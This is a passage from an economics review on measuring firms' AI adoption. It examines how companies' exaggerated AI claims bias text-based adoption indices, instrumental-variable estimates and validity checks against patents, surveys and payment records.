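GenesisAI and its founder, Archil Cheishvili, settled without admitting the allegations, which were of negligence, not deliberate fraud. Cheishvili will pay about $109,000 in total, subject to court approval. The disputed statements were about demand and revenue, so checking only whether the company was working on AI would not have revealed the problem.

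These few cases cannot show how common exaggeration is, because the SEC brings cases only where it finds enough evidence and has authority to act. Private lawsuits are more numerous but contain allegations that a court may reject. In *Inflated AI claims are under fire*, Weiner (2026), a securities litigation lawyer, counts 51 AI-related class actions by American investors in five years, most of which allege that a company overstated its AI. Weiner notes that in many of the newer disputes, investors argue that a company's AI is real but does little for its revenue or profit margins. Even if they are right, the company has adopted AI, but it may still have low AI capability, because capability depends on results.

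## How hype biases estimates that use the index

A startup that exaggerates its AI gets a higher score on an index of AI mentions than its ability warrants. Such errors can make AI look either more or less useful than it is, depending on whether exaggeration itself brings a startup more money, customers or products.

### A model of the error

Suppose that a startup's score on the index is

X = A + H + u

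where A is its AI capability, H is hype and u is random error, such as a keyword that matched the wrong word. The outcome, for example the number of new products, is

Y = bA + dH + e

Here b is the true effect of capability, d is the effect of hype, and e is everything else that affects the outcome. Hype can itself affect the outcome if, say, a much-discussed startup raises more money and spends it on development. We assume for now that A, H, u and e are unrelated to each other.

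The slope from a regression of Y on X is their covariance (how far they rise and fall together) divided by the variance of X. Unrelated quantities have a covariance of zero, so only two terms remain when one multiplies out the covariance of A + H + u with bA + dH + e. These are b times the variance of A and d times the variance of H. The slope is therefore

slope = (b Var A + d Var H) / (Var A + Var H + Var u)

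Without hype, the estimate becomes b × Var A / (Var A + Var u), so random error alone shrinks it towards zero. If capability and random error have equal variance, the estimate is half the true effect.

Suppose that capability has no effect (b = 0), hype has an effect of 1 (d = 1), the two have equal variance and there is no random error. The slope is then 0.5. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but no closer to capability's true effect of 0. The slope is also 0.5 if b = 1 and d = 0, so the regression cannot show whether only capability matters or only hype does.

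In general, the slope is a weighted average of b, d and zero. Without random error, hype inflates the estimate if d is larger than b and shrinks it if d is smaller. Hype that has no effect on the outcome pulls the slope toward zero, as random error does. Evidence that companies exaggerate therefore does not by itself show that published effects are too large.

Capability and hype are probably related in practice, because a capable startup has more to publicize or to keep secret. But in the example with equal variances and no random error, the slope is (b + d)/2 whatever the correlation between A and H, as long as it is above −1.

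There is some evidence that hype brings companies resources. *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of AI words in Chinese listed companies' annual reports with the number predicted from each company's AI patents, finances and industry. Companies that used more AI words than predicted were more likely to receive a government innovation subsidy the following year, but the effect was modest. Judging from the published coefficient, using about 2.7 times as many AI words as predicted raised the probability by at most 4.5 percentage points.

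Xu and colleagues interpret this as successful deception. But a company that uses AI well and patents nothing would also have more AI words than expected, and it might deserve its subsidy. They also found that the same companies were more likely to break regulations later, which fits exaggeration better than it fits unpatented AI use.

### Adding sources removes random error but not hype

A common reason to combine several sources is to reduce random errors. A stray keyword match in a job posting is unrelated to one in a news report, so the average of three sources has a third of the random variance of one. But averaging does not reduce hype that all three sources share.

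The table shows the slope when capability, hype and each source's random error all have a variance of 1.

| Sources averaged | No hype, b = 1 | Shared hype, b = 1 and d = 0 | Shared hype, b = 0 and d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True effect of capability | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last column, each additional source moves the estimate further from the true value. Shared hype also raises the correlation between any two sources from 0.5 to 0.67, so a high correlation between news reports and WeChat articles is weak evidence that they measure ability.

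A principal component can make the problem worse because it gives more weight to sources that move together. Suppose that WeChat articles and news reports contain the same hype but job postings contain none. If hype varies as much as capability, it accounts for 25 percent of the component's variance and 22 percent of the variance of a plain sum of z-scores, so the choice between the two methods hardly matters. If the standard deviation of hype is twice that of capability, the shares rise to 57 and 46 percent. Job postings alone would then be a better measure, since half of their variance comes from capability.

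### What firm and year effects leave behind

Some hype is permanent, because certain founders always talk a lot. Some is common to all firms, as when a victory by AlphaGo put AI in the headlines. A startup's hype in a given year can be written as

hype = permanent level + responsiveness × public excitement about AI + everything else

Firm effects remove each firm's permanent level of AI mentions, and year effects remove the average response to public excitement, but differences in how strongly firms respond remain. Suppose one startup responds to public excitement with 20 extra AI mentions and another with none. If these two were the whole sample, the year effect would subtract 10 from each, leaving the first startup 10 above its usual level and the second 10 below. If investors put more money into the first startup that year, and it develops more products as a result, the regression wrongly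 attributes the extra products to AI.

Firm effects can even make the bias worse. Capability probably changes slowly, while a startup can change its publicity in a week. Suppose that capability and hype vary equally across all firm-years, but 80 percent of the variance in capability is permanent, compared with 20 percent of the variance in hype. After firm effects, hype accounts for four-fifths of the remaining variance in the index. The slope then rises from 0.5 to 0.8 if only hype affects the outcome, and falls from 0.5 to 0.2 if only capability does. This is a realistic worry because Li found that, among American companies, an increase in a company's talk about AI does not predict a later increase in its AI staff.

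A researcher can remove more of the hype by giving every industry and every province its own set of year effects, as Xu and colleagues do. A wave of excitement about medical AI would then not affect the comparison between medical startups and others. Wang and Wu use only firm and year effects. Adding industry-year and province-year effects would completely absorb their two instrumental variables, which vary only by province and year or by industry and year.

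### The argument from missed adopters

Wang and Wu say that missing some adopters leads them to understate the benefits of AI, and a numerical example shows when this is true. Suppose that a startup with AI develops 10 products a year and a startup without it develops 6, a true difference of 4. The index divides 200 startups into 100 with AI mentions and 100 without.

| Errors in the classification | Average with AI mentions | Average without | Measured difference |
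|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 25 of the startups without mentions secretly use AI | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Also, 25 of those with mentions have no AI and develop 6 products | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| The same, but those 25 develop 18 products | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Missed adopters and false claims by ordinary startups both reduce the measured difference. But the argument fails in the last row, where the startups that exaggerate are also unusually productive for another reason, such as the money their publicity attracts. In this example, the measured difference exceeds the true one if the exaggerating startups develop more than 14 products on average.

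The argument is less convincing for AI than for the lean startup method, for which Wang and Wu developed it. A startup gains little by pretending to run A/B tests, but in the late 2010s it could impress investors by claiming to use AI. Wang and Wu acknowledge that startups may exaggerate their AI to attract investors, and respond that AI mentions rise with AI patents. But in the model, the index would rise with patents as long as it reflected any capability, no matter how much hype it also reflected.

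### Regional policies and industry news as instruments

An instrumental variable offers a way out if it changes AI capability and is unrelated to hype and everything else that affects the outcome. Suppose that one more unit of the instrument raises capability by p and hype by q, and also raises the outcome directly by g. The instrumental estimate is then

estimate = (bp + dq + g) / (p + q)

Random error drops out of the formula because the instrument doesn't affect it. If q and g are both zero, the estimate equals b, which is what the researcher wants. The estimate is 0.5 again if the instrument raises hype and capability equally, only hype affects the outcome, and the instrument has no direct effect on the outcome.

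Wang and Wu use two sets of instruments. The first is the number of AI policies in a startup's province. They collected 3,231 provincial policies that contain AI keywords, many of which offer cash subsidies or tax reductions. They argue that such incentives often come as a surprise and lower the cost of adopting AI. Each additional policy is associated with an increase in the index of 0.0022 points at a software company and 0.0038 at a maker of physical products. The software figure is equivalent to about a fifth of one AI job posting. The policies cover 26 regions over ten years, so the instrument varies across only 260 region-years. Startups in the same region share the same policies, and nothing in the paper indicates that the published standard errors allow for this, so they may be too small.

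A subsidy for AI rewards a company for doing AI work, but may also reward it for calling its existing work AI. One policy that Wang and Wu quote lets companies deduct 175 percent of their research spending in fields such as AI from taxable income. At China's standard corporate tax rate of 25 percent, a profitable company saves an extra 18.75 yuan in tax for every 100 yuan of ordinary expenses it moves into this category.

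Chinese companies have responded to a similar incentive by relabelling other expenses as research. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a programme that cuts the tax rate to 15 percent for high-tech companies whose research spending exceeds a set share of sales. A 2008 reform set this share at 3, 4 or 6 percent, depending on the company's size. Many companies reported spending just above the threshold, and their other administrative expenses were abruptly lower at that point, which suggests that they had reported some of these expenses as research. Chen and colleagues estimate that 24.2 percent of reported research spending was relabelled. The programme also required companies to sell "high-tech" products, and companies could easily influence what counted as high-tech.

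This evidence covers research spending in tax returns, whereas Wang and Wu's index uses job postings, articles and news. A company that claims an AI tax break also has a reason to describe itself publicly as an AI company, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Three-quarters of the reported research spending was real, so such incentives probably do raise capability. If a quarter of the policies' effect on the index were relabelling, and only hype affected the outcome (b = 0, d = 1, g = 0), the instrumental estimate would be about 0.25, which is closer than 0.5 to the true value of 0.

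The second instrument is the number of news reports about other companies in the same industry adopting AI. Wang and Wu reason that a startup is likely to imitate its competitors. But it may also imitate their publicity, since a startup whose rivals all advertise their AI has good reason to mention its own. The startup's own news coverage is also part of the index. An editor who becomes interested in medical AI will probably commission articles about several medical startups, which raises both the instrument and the index without any change in the startups. It is therefore hard to rule out that hype affects this instrument. Wang and Wu's main table combines the two instruments. Separate estimates would have been more informative, because a large difference between them would have been a sign that at least one instrument was invalid or that the two instruments affected different startups.

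One of the index's own sources could also serve as an instrument for another. Suppose again that only job postings are free of hype. A researcher who uses AI postings as an instrument for WeChat articles gets the correct answer, b. If the researcher reverses the roles, the estimate is b + d × Var H / Var A, which is too large if hype raises the outcome. Comparing the two estimates, with the counts on comparable scales, would be an easy way to check for hype that is in one source but not the other.

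### The test on non-adopters

Wang and Wu recognise that provinces with many AI policies may also be richer or have better startups. If so, the policies should be associated with more products even at startups that don't use AI. To check this, they estimate the association between the instruments and next year's products separately for adopters and non-adopters. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Extra products per unit of the instrument | AI adopters | Non-adopters |
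|---|---|---|
| Software copyrights, per AI policy | 0.025 (0.005) | −0.003 (0.007) |
| Product trademarks, per AI policy | 0.076 (0.026) | 0.015 (0.011) |
| Software copyrights, per industry news report | 0.011 (0.006) | 0.015 (0.010) |
| Product trademarks, per industry news report | 0.031 (0.017) | 0.006 (0.006) |

They conclude that the instruments work only through AI adoption, because none of the estimates for non-adopters is statistically significant. The results for policies support this. Both estimates are much smaller for non-adopters, which makes it less likely that general regional prosperity explains the association. For industry news at software companies, however, the estimate is larger for non-adopters than for adopters, and it is too imprecise to show whether news affects non-adopters.

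The test has a more basic weakness in how it defines a non-adopter. A startup counts as an adopter from the year of its first AI job posting, article, news report or patent, so non-adopters have no AI mentions and no AI hype that the index could detect. If a policy led startups to talk about AI, and the talk brought in money for new products, this would happen only at startups with AI mentions. The test would therefore give the same result as if the policy had improved their AI. It cannot separate capability from hype, though it can detect effects that do not involve AI mentions.

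The instruments may also affect which startups count as adopters. If AI policies lead every fast-growing startup to mention AI, the remaining non-adopters are startups that aren't growing fast, and they would register few new products whatever their province's policies.

The published figures make the groups even harder to interpret. Non-adopters that make physical products account for 4,450 firm-years, or 58 percent of the full sample. If none of them had any AI mentions, all would have the lowest possible score, −0.96, and so would the median firm-year. But the median is −0.08, so either the number of non-adopters or their description must be wrong.

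*Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* uses a better definition in a similar test on listed Chinese companies. It treats a company as a non-adopter if it has no AI job postings and no AI assets, even if the company talks about AI in its annual report. The instrument combines regional AI policies with how far AI has spread in the company's technical field. It predicts higher revenue per employee at adopters (0.038, with a standard error of 0.012) but not at non-adopters (−0.004, with a standard error of 0.017). This is some evidence that the effect doesn't work through talk alone. However, the keywords for AI assets include "computer", "software" and "website", so a company with no such assets is unusual. Non-adopters also make up 24 percent of the observations in this test, although the summary statistics imply that at most a few percent of companies had no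 AI assets.

### Why the instrumental estimates are larger

Wang and Wu's instrumental estimates are larger than their ordinary regression estimates, but they should be smaller if hype inflated the ordinary estimates and the instruments removed it. The estimate per point of the index rises from 1.02 to 1.99 for software copyrights and from 4.32 to 20.3 for product trademarks. Because of these large increases, Wang and Wu discuss only the sign of the instrumental estimates, though they add that the true effects may be larger than the ordinary regressions suggest.

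Random error is one possible cause, since it shrinks the ordinary estimate but not the instrumental one. To explain the trademark results by itself, it would have to make up 79 percent of the variation in the index that remains after fixed effects and controls, compared with 49 percent for the software results. The same keywords and sources produced both sets of scores, so although the index may be noisier for one type of company, a gap this large would need an explanation.

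Another possibility is that the instruments measure the effect on an unusual group of startups. An instrumental estimate reflects only those that change their AI activity because of a policy or news about competitors. These startups may have had good uses for AI but lacked the money to start. Their gains could then be well above average, and the estimate would be accurate only for them.

Even a small direct effect of the policies on products would also raise the estimate substantially, because the formula divides by the instrument's effect on the index, which is only 0.0038 points per policy at makers of physical products. If 100 more AI policies in a province led directly to one extra trademark per startup, for example because the province also paid for registrations, the instrumental estimate would rise by about 2.6. Six extra trademarks per 100 policies, a tenth of the average company's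 yearly trademarks, would account for the whole gap between 4.32 and 20.3. The regions in the data issued an average of 124 AI policies each. If the figure of 0.015 for non-adopters is a direct effect of the policies, it would account for about a quarter of the gap.

Finally, the instruments may pick up more hype than the ordinary regression does, which would raise the estimate if hype affects the outcome more than capability does. Wang and Wu's results cannot show which of these causes matters most.

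The instrumental estimates for trademarks are also inconsistent with each other. In the ordinary regressions, the effects on first releases (2.49) and later versions (1.83) add up to the total effect of 4.32. The instrumental estimates are 10.1 and 18.8, which add up to 28.9, but the estimate for the total is 20.3. The three instrumental regressions use the same companies and instruments, so their estimates should add up at least roughly. This is another reason to ignore their exact size.

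*Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* uses policies as an instrument, which makes its main estimates 10 to 20 times larger, and interprets the increase as a sign that the true effects are larger too. But if random error were the only cause of the increase, more than 90 percent of the remaining variation in the paper's AI index would have to be noise, which would be a reason to distrust the index. The instrument is also fairly weak. A common measure of its strength is about 8, below the traditional minimum of 10, and weak instruments can produce very erratic estimates.

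### Outcomes that hype can move

Wang and Wu worry that copyrights and trademarks may not reflect how well a startup is doing, so they repeat their analysis with the logarithm of the funding a startup receives the following year and with an index of how often people search for it on Baidu, China's main search engine. They use searches because earlier research found that online traffic can predict revenue. Startups that score higher on the AI index do better on both outcomes. Each additional point is associated with an increase in log funding of 0.218 at software companies and 0.485 at makers of physical products, or about 24 and 62 percent more funding if one takes the logarithms at face value.

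These results help check whether copyrights and trademarks are misleading measures of success, but they don't test for hype, because a model in which only hype matters also predicts positive results for funding and searches. Investors may fund a startup because they have read about its AI, and people search for a company after seeing it in the news, so d is probably larger for funding and searches than for products.

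Lenders seem to have rewarded AI talk during the years that Wang and Wu study. Xu and colleagues found that, before 2021, listed companies that used more AI words than expected from their patents paid less for debt. The difference was about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points of total liabilities, compared with an average cost of 1.69 percent. The gap narrowed to 0.10 to 0.15 points after China's 14th Five-Year Plan made AI a national priority in 2021. Xu and colleagues suggest that the plan led lenders to examine AI claims more closely, but the gap had already started to narrow the year before, so the plan may not be the only reason.

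If the reward for hype can shrink this quickly, the association between an AI index and funding can weaken even if AI remains just as useful. A researcher who extended Wang and Wu's funding analysis beyond 2020 could mistake investors' growing scepticism for declining returns to AI. Share prices pose a similar problem. Li found that the initial gain from talk about AI later reverses, so a study that measures returns over three days could reach a different conclusion from one that measures them over a year.

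Product counts are less sensitive to hype because a company has to register something, but hype can still inflate them. The median maker of physical products in Wang and Wu's data has about 34 employees and registers 44 trademarks a year. It can hardly be launching more than one product per employee every year, so many of the trademarks must protect additional names, logos or categories of goods. A startup that cares a lot about its image may register more of these and also publish more about AI. Software copyrights, at about nine a year, are a more plausible count of products.

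A better outcome is the number of product certificates from independent bodies, which Wang and Wu use to measure quality. Publicity alone should not help a product pass an outside inspection. They report results for particular combinations of AI and lean startup practices, some of them positive, but no estimate for the AI index as a whole. That estimate would help show whether hype drives the main results. If it does, the index should predict funding and searches well but certificates poorly.

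### Measuring the lean startup method from the same texts

Hype is a particular concern for Wang and Wu's central claim, that AI works best together with the lean startup method, because they measure both from the same job postings, articles and news reports. Their keywords for the method include "experimentation", "validation" and "A/B testing". An advertisement for a machine-learning engineer can raise a firm's scores for both AI and the method, since it may well ask for several of these skills. Validating a model on new data, for example, is routine in that job. Wang and Wu's own example of a posting that shows controlled experimentation is one usually titled "Data Scientist".

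In the first test of the claim, startups that score higher on the method index also tend to score higher on the AI index, with a correlation of 0.39. But shared hype would produce a correlation even if startups adopted AI and the method independently. If hype made up 39 percent of the variance of each index, it would account for the whole correlation. A startup that publishes more articles of every kind would also tend to score higher on both indices.

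Wang and Wu acknowledge the overlap but say that their second test, the interaction between the two scores, can rule out a serious one. If the overlap were serious, they argue, few startups would score high on one index and low on the other, and the data would contain too little information to produce a statistically significant interaction. But a significant result shows at most that the indices differ enough to estimate an interaction, and the estimate can still be biased.

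They also argue that an interaction is hard to produce by accident, because a bias would have to appear only when a startup has both AI and the method. Shared hype can do this. If the AI score is A + H and the method score is L + H, where L is real use of the method, their product is

(A + H) × (L + H) = AL + AH + LH + H²

The last term depends on hype alone. Three startups with no AI, no lean method and hype of 0, 1 and 2 would score 0, 1 and 2 on both indices, and multiplying each startup's two scores gives 0, 1 and 4. If the most hyped startups attract a disproportionate share of the money, and the three therefore develop 0, 1 and 4 extra products, the interaction term fits perfectly even though neither AI nor the lean method has any effect.

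Wang and Wu's results for separate types of AI and lean method are better evidence against this explanation than their argument about statistical significance. They divide AI into a type that discovers new insights and one that optimises existing processes, and the lean method into prototyping and controlled experiments. General hype should raise all four scores and make all four interactions positive, but some are positive and some negative. For first releases, the four interactions add up to 0.00 copyrights at software companies and 0.08 trademarks at makers of physical products. For later versions, they add up to 0.17 and 1.57. Wang and Wu use the mixed signs to argue that spare resources do not explain their results, and the same reasoning applies to hype. This evidence is not conclusive, because the coefficients on four closely related variables in one regression can easily have opposite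 signs by chance.

A more direct check would be to exclude every document that matches both keyword lists and rerun the regression. Wang and Wu could also measure AI from job postings and the lean method from WeChat articles, then swap the sources. If the interaction appeared in both versions, documents counted in both measures could not explain it. Exaggeration still could, because a startup that exaggerates in its articles may do the same in its job postings.

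## Checking the proxies against patents, surveys and spending

Researchers who suspect that an index like Wang and Wu's measures publicity can compare it with patents, survey answers and payments for AI services, which publicity affects less. These records don't measure AI capability directly either, so each comparison shows only how closely two imperfect measures agree.

### Three questions to ask of any index

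A proxy has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing. Here, firms that score high on the index should also score high on a measure of AI built from different records. Babina and colleagues tested for this by comparing job postings with résumés, and Li did so by comparing companies' talk about AI with their AI staff.

Discriminant validity means that a proxy is not too closely related to things it isn't supposed to measure. A mathematics exam full of long word problems may lack it, because good readers will do well even if they are weak at mathematics. An AI index should be more closely related to a firm's AI capability than to its size, recruitment or publicity.

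An index of AI capability has predictive validity if it forecasts results that AI capability should produce. One test is whether it still predicts those results after controlling for the firm's size and earlier growth. Wang and Wu's main regression partly tests this, but an index that measured only hype could pass if hype brought in money for new products.

An index can pass one test and fail another. For example, a company's number of employees would probably pass a convergent test against AI patents, because large companies have more patents of every kind, but headcount doesn't measure AI capability.

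### The patent check

Wang and Wu tested for exaggeration by comparing each of their three sources with AI patents. They counted a patent as AI-related if it fell into certain international patent classes or had an AI keyword in its title or abstract. About 2,000 of the startups' 85,000 patents qualified. They kept only companies with at least one patent of any kind, which left 4,413 firm-years, or 41 percent of the data. They regressed the cumulative number of AI patents on each source separately, without controls.

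All three associations are positive and statistically significant, but the published R-squared values are too low for the strong correlation that Wang and Wu describe. R-squared is the share of the variation in AI patents that each source accounts for. With one explanatory variable, the correlation is the square root of R-squared.

| Source | R-squared | Correlation with AI patents | Implied correlation with capability |
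|---|---|---|---|
| AI WeChat articles | 0.006 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| AI news reports | 0.025 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| AI job postings | 0.062 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The last column depends on an assumption about patents, explained below. Even job postings explain only 6 percent of the variation in AI patents, and WeChat articles explain less than 1 percent.

A weak association can be statistically significant if the sample is large. With 4,413 independent observations, any correlation above about 0.03 passes the usual test. These observations aren't independent, because a startup's patent total changes little from year to year. If they contained only as much information as 700 separate companies, the threshold would be about 0.07, and the WeChat correlation would only just pass. In either case, the test shows that the relationship is unlikely to be zero, but not that someone could use WeChat articles to tell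 which startups have AI patents.

Wang and Wu also ran the regressions with firm fixed effects, which gave much higher R-squared values of 0.687, 0.696 and 0.686. These values include everything that the firm effects explain. Giving each startup its own average is enough to predict most of its patent total, because a company with 50 AI patents one year will have at least 50 the next. The three values are almost the same although the sources' own R-squared values differ tenfold, which suggests that the firm effects account for nearly all of the explained variation. If the firm effects alone explained 68 percent of the variation, adding a column of random numbers would also give an R-squared of about 0.68. The paper doesn't report the R-squared for firm effects alone, so readers can't tell how much the AI mentions add.

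The paper also does not report how the combined index correlates with AI patents, but this can be estimated for an equally weighted index. If every pair of sources had a correlation of 0.2 in this sample, the index would correlate with AI patents at 0.24. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be 0.20. Job postings alone have a slightly stronger correlation with AI patents than the index does in either case. On this evidence, adding WeChat articles and news reports does not strengthen the index's correlation with patents. The within-firm slopes gave a better case for equal weights, because they were more alike once standardised.

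### Why patents are an imperfect standard

A low correlation with patents could also mean that patents are a poor measure of AI capability. If the errors in two measures are unrelated,

correlation of source with patents = correlation of source with capability × correlation of patents with capability

The last column of the table assumes that AI patents correlate with capability at 0.5. Job postings would then also correlate with capability at 0.5, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, their correlation with patents. If patents correlate with capability at only 0.3, the correlation for job postings rises to 0.83. The proxies could therefore be better than they look if patents are a poor measure of capability, so the patent check can't show how good they are.

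AI patents are a questionable standard for startups. The 2,000 patents average little more than one per startup in the full sample, and many startups must have none. A company that keeps its methods secret, or builds good products with freely available models, may have nothing to patent. Wang and Wu also use broad patent classes that include fuzzy logic, quantum computers and artificial life, so a quantum computing startup could look strong in AI.

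The formula also fails if the errors are related, and some of them probably are. Larger startups have more patents and more documents of every kind, and the simple regressions don't control for size. A startup that readily calls its products AI can do so in both patent abstracts and job advertisements. Errors like these raise the correlation without improving accuracy, so the true relationship with capability could be weaker than the table implies.

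The patent check also doesn't test how well the index works for startups without patents, which make up 59 percent of the firm-years in the main analysis. Wang and Wu dropped these startups because some companies never apply for patents. That is reasonable, since a zero for such a company is weak evidence about its AI capability.

### Recruitment, permits and other patents

The paper's table of correlations allows a rough test of discriminant validity. The index has a correlation of 0.41 with total job posts, which is higher than the correlation between any of its sources and AI patents. Its correlation with the number of employees is only 0.16.

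The index also correlates at 0.30 with administrative approvals (permits and similar decisions from government departments) and at 0.28 with patents of all kinds, almost 98 percent of which have nothing to do with AI. These correlations come from the full sample, so they are not strictly comparable with those in the patent check. Still, the index is about as closely related to patents in general as its best source is to AI patents, which should not be true of a measure of AI capability.

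More surprisingly, the table gives correlations of only 0.31 and 0.37 between the AI index and Wang and Wu's indices for AI that discovers new insights and AI that optimises existing processes. Those indices use subsets of the same AI documents, so one would expect them to correlate more strongly with the AI index than total job posts do. Either most AI documents belong to neither type, or the table contains a mistake.

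A sharper test would compare how well AI mentions predict AI patents with how well they predict other patents at firms of the same size. If they predict AI patents much better, the mentions contain information specific to AI. Wang and Wu have all the data for this test.

### Three quarters of the startups

Wang and Wu classify 75 percent of the software companies and 73 percent of the makers of physical products as having adopted AI at some point between 2011 and 2020. The figures are high mainly because a startup needs only one AI mention to count as an adopter and then keeps that label permanently. If one in five of the startups without an AI mention got its first each year, 74 percent of all startups would have one within six years, even if few mentioned AI in any particular year.

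False matches would add more adopters to the count, especially among startups with many documents. If each document has a 1 percent chance of a false match, a startup with 100 documents and no AI has a 63 percent chance of being counted as an adopter.

This matters for one of their results, because they date each startup's adoption from its first AI mention and track its products before and after. Products increased about a year after adoption at software startups that also used the lean startup method, but changed little at those that didn't. A startup with one stray match in 2014 and a real AI team from 2018 would be dated four years too early. Random dating errors would tend to hide an effect, but a first mention could also coincide with a first funding round, which would create a false one.

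Official surveys are hard to compare with these figures. They include other countries and later years, count hairdressers and builders as well as venture-backed startups, and usually cover the previous two weeks instead of a whole decade. They therefore don't rule out a rate of 75 percent. But that rate is the share of startups that have ever had an AI mention, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the share of Chinese startups using AI.

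### Why American surveys range from 18 to 78 percent

Until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked American businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025, according to Goldschlag. In November 2025 the bureau changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", and the share jumped to 17.3 percent. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that it had reached 24.6 percent by early October 2026. The new wording thus raised the share by about as much as the next eleven months of growth did.

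The change in wording affected some industries far more than others. A furniture factory that used AI only to write advertisements could correctly have answered no before and yes afterwards. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the new wording raised the rate in manufacturing by 7.5 percentage points, or 159 percent, and in professional services by 10.6 points, or 47 percent. These figures imply that professional firms were almost five times as likely as manufacturers to report AI under the old wording and less than three times as likely under the new one. An index could therefore agree more closely with one version of the survey than with the other.

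Other surveys give much higher figures. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026) states that two-thirds of Texas firms reported using AI in May 2026, up from 40 percent two years earlier. The national rate that spring was between 17 and 20 percent (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). The true rate in Texas can hardly be more than three times the national rate, so most of the gap must come from differences in the questions and in which firms answer them.

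Allen compares the Census survey, which found that 18 percent of firms used AI at the end of 2025, with two other surveys from that time. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of business executives, firms employing 78 percent of workers used AI, and firms employing 54 percent of workers used large language models. In a survey of individuals, 41 percent of workers used generative AI at work.

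Allen thinks the surveys' results differ mainly because of what each survey counts. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of American firms but have only 27 percent of the workers. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the rate is higher when weighted by employment than when every firm counts equally. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that the Census rate among firms with at least 250 employees had reached 40.7 percent by October 2026.

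But weighting seems to explain less of the gap than Allen suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* calculates weighted and unweighted rates from a single Census survey, and weighting by employment raises the rate from 18 to 32 percent. That accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the Census figure and the executives' 78 percent. The rest must come from other differences, such as the wording of the questions, the firms that agree to take part and the people who answer. Executives may know more about their firm's AI than whoever fills in a Census form, or may feel they ought to be using it. About 10 or 11 percent of Census respondents said they did not know, so even if all their firms used AI, the gap would remain large.

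A high adoption rate can also coexist with very little use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) analyses the four-country survey of executives mentioned in the first section. It found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In the survey of American workers, 41 percent had used generative AI at work, but only 12 percent had used it daily in the previous week. A yes-or-no question doesn't distinguish a firm where one person tries a chatbot once a week from a firm that runs its warehouse with AI.

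### Vacancies beside the Census survey

In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Federal Reserve economists Liu and Webber (2026) combined vacancy data with the Census survey to study whether AI reduces hiring. They used the Census adoption rates of 72 industries and, for about a million individual firms, Lightcast's record of whether earlier postings required AI or machine-learning skills. Neither measure was associated with fewer job postings later.

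In 2025, 5.5 percent of the firms had an AI posting, while 10 percent of Census respondents reported using AI under the old wording. These rates do not show how much the two groups overlap. Even if every firm with an AI posting used AI, postings would identify at most 55 percent of AI users, or about 31 percent based on the 18 percent rate from the new wording. These limits are approximate because Lightcast covers only firms that advertise online. Liu and Webber acknowledge that a required AI skill indicates particularly intensive use.

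They could have tested convergent validity directly by calculating how closely the two measures agree across the 72 industries, but they don't report this. Their results are somewhat reassuring about discriminant validity. When a firm increased the share of its postings that required AI skills, its total postings rose only very slightly in the following months, and after a year there was no difference. A share of postings therefore seems much less tied to general recruitment than Wang and Wu's counts are.

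### What payments show

Payment records avoid some of the weaknesses of surveys because nobody has to remember or interpret anything. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. This is more than twice the Census rate for about the same time, but it appears to cover only customers of the expense-management company Ramp. Firms that choose a new payments platform may also be quicker to try AI.

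Ramp counts any positive payment, so it treats a $20 subscription the same as a $2 million contract and includes subscriptions that nobody uses. Payment records also miss free chatbots, accounts that employees pay for themselves, and AI included in the price of other software. A firm that runs a free open-weight model on its own computers may pay no AI supplier.

The correlation of 0.87 between Ramp's figures and Yu and colleagues' annual-report scores compares industries, so agreement about individual firms could be much weaker. If differences between industries made up 20 percent of the variation in each measure, and the measures were unrelated within industries, a correlation of 0.87 between industry averages would imply a correlation of only 0.2 × 0.87, or 0.17, across individual firms. The industry-level correlation would then be of little use to a researcher who wants to know which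 of two software startups is better at AI.

The benchmarks differ in what they count and what they miss:

| What is counted | Period | Rate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese startups that have ever had an AI mention or AI patent | 2011–2020 | 73–75% | Silent users; whether use continued |
| US firms with an AI job posting | 2025 | 5.5% | Bought AI; retrained staff |
| US firms using AI (Census survey) | Sept.–Oct. 2026 | 24.6% | Intensity; use the respondent doesn't know about |
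| Surveyed Texas firms using AI | May 2026 | Two-thirds | Intensity; firms unlike those surveyed |
| US workers whose firm uses AI (executive survey) | Nov. 2025 | 78% | How many of them use it |
| US workers using generative AI at work | Nov. 2025 | 41% | Other AI; results for the firm |
| Businesses paying for AI, apparently Ramp customers | Sept. 2026 | More than half | Free or bundled AI; whether anyone uses it |

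None of these rates measures capability, so a low correlation with one of them need not count against an index.

### Whether AI scores predict growth

In *Do AI Adoption Signals Predict Company Performance?*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested several public measures of AI against the revenue growth of about 400 large American companies in early 2026. The study is a student project at Carnegie Mellon University with Larridin, which sells AI scores. The table shows the difference in growth, in percentage points, between the lowest- and highest-ranked company on each measure as the researchers add controls.

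| Measure | No controls | Industry | Also size | Also earlier growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larridin's overall AI score | 9.5 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| AI share of job postings | 2.6 | 2.1 | −0.4 | −2.7 |
| Concreteness of AI statements | 12.9 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 8.0 |

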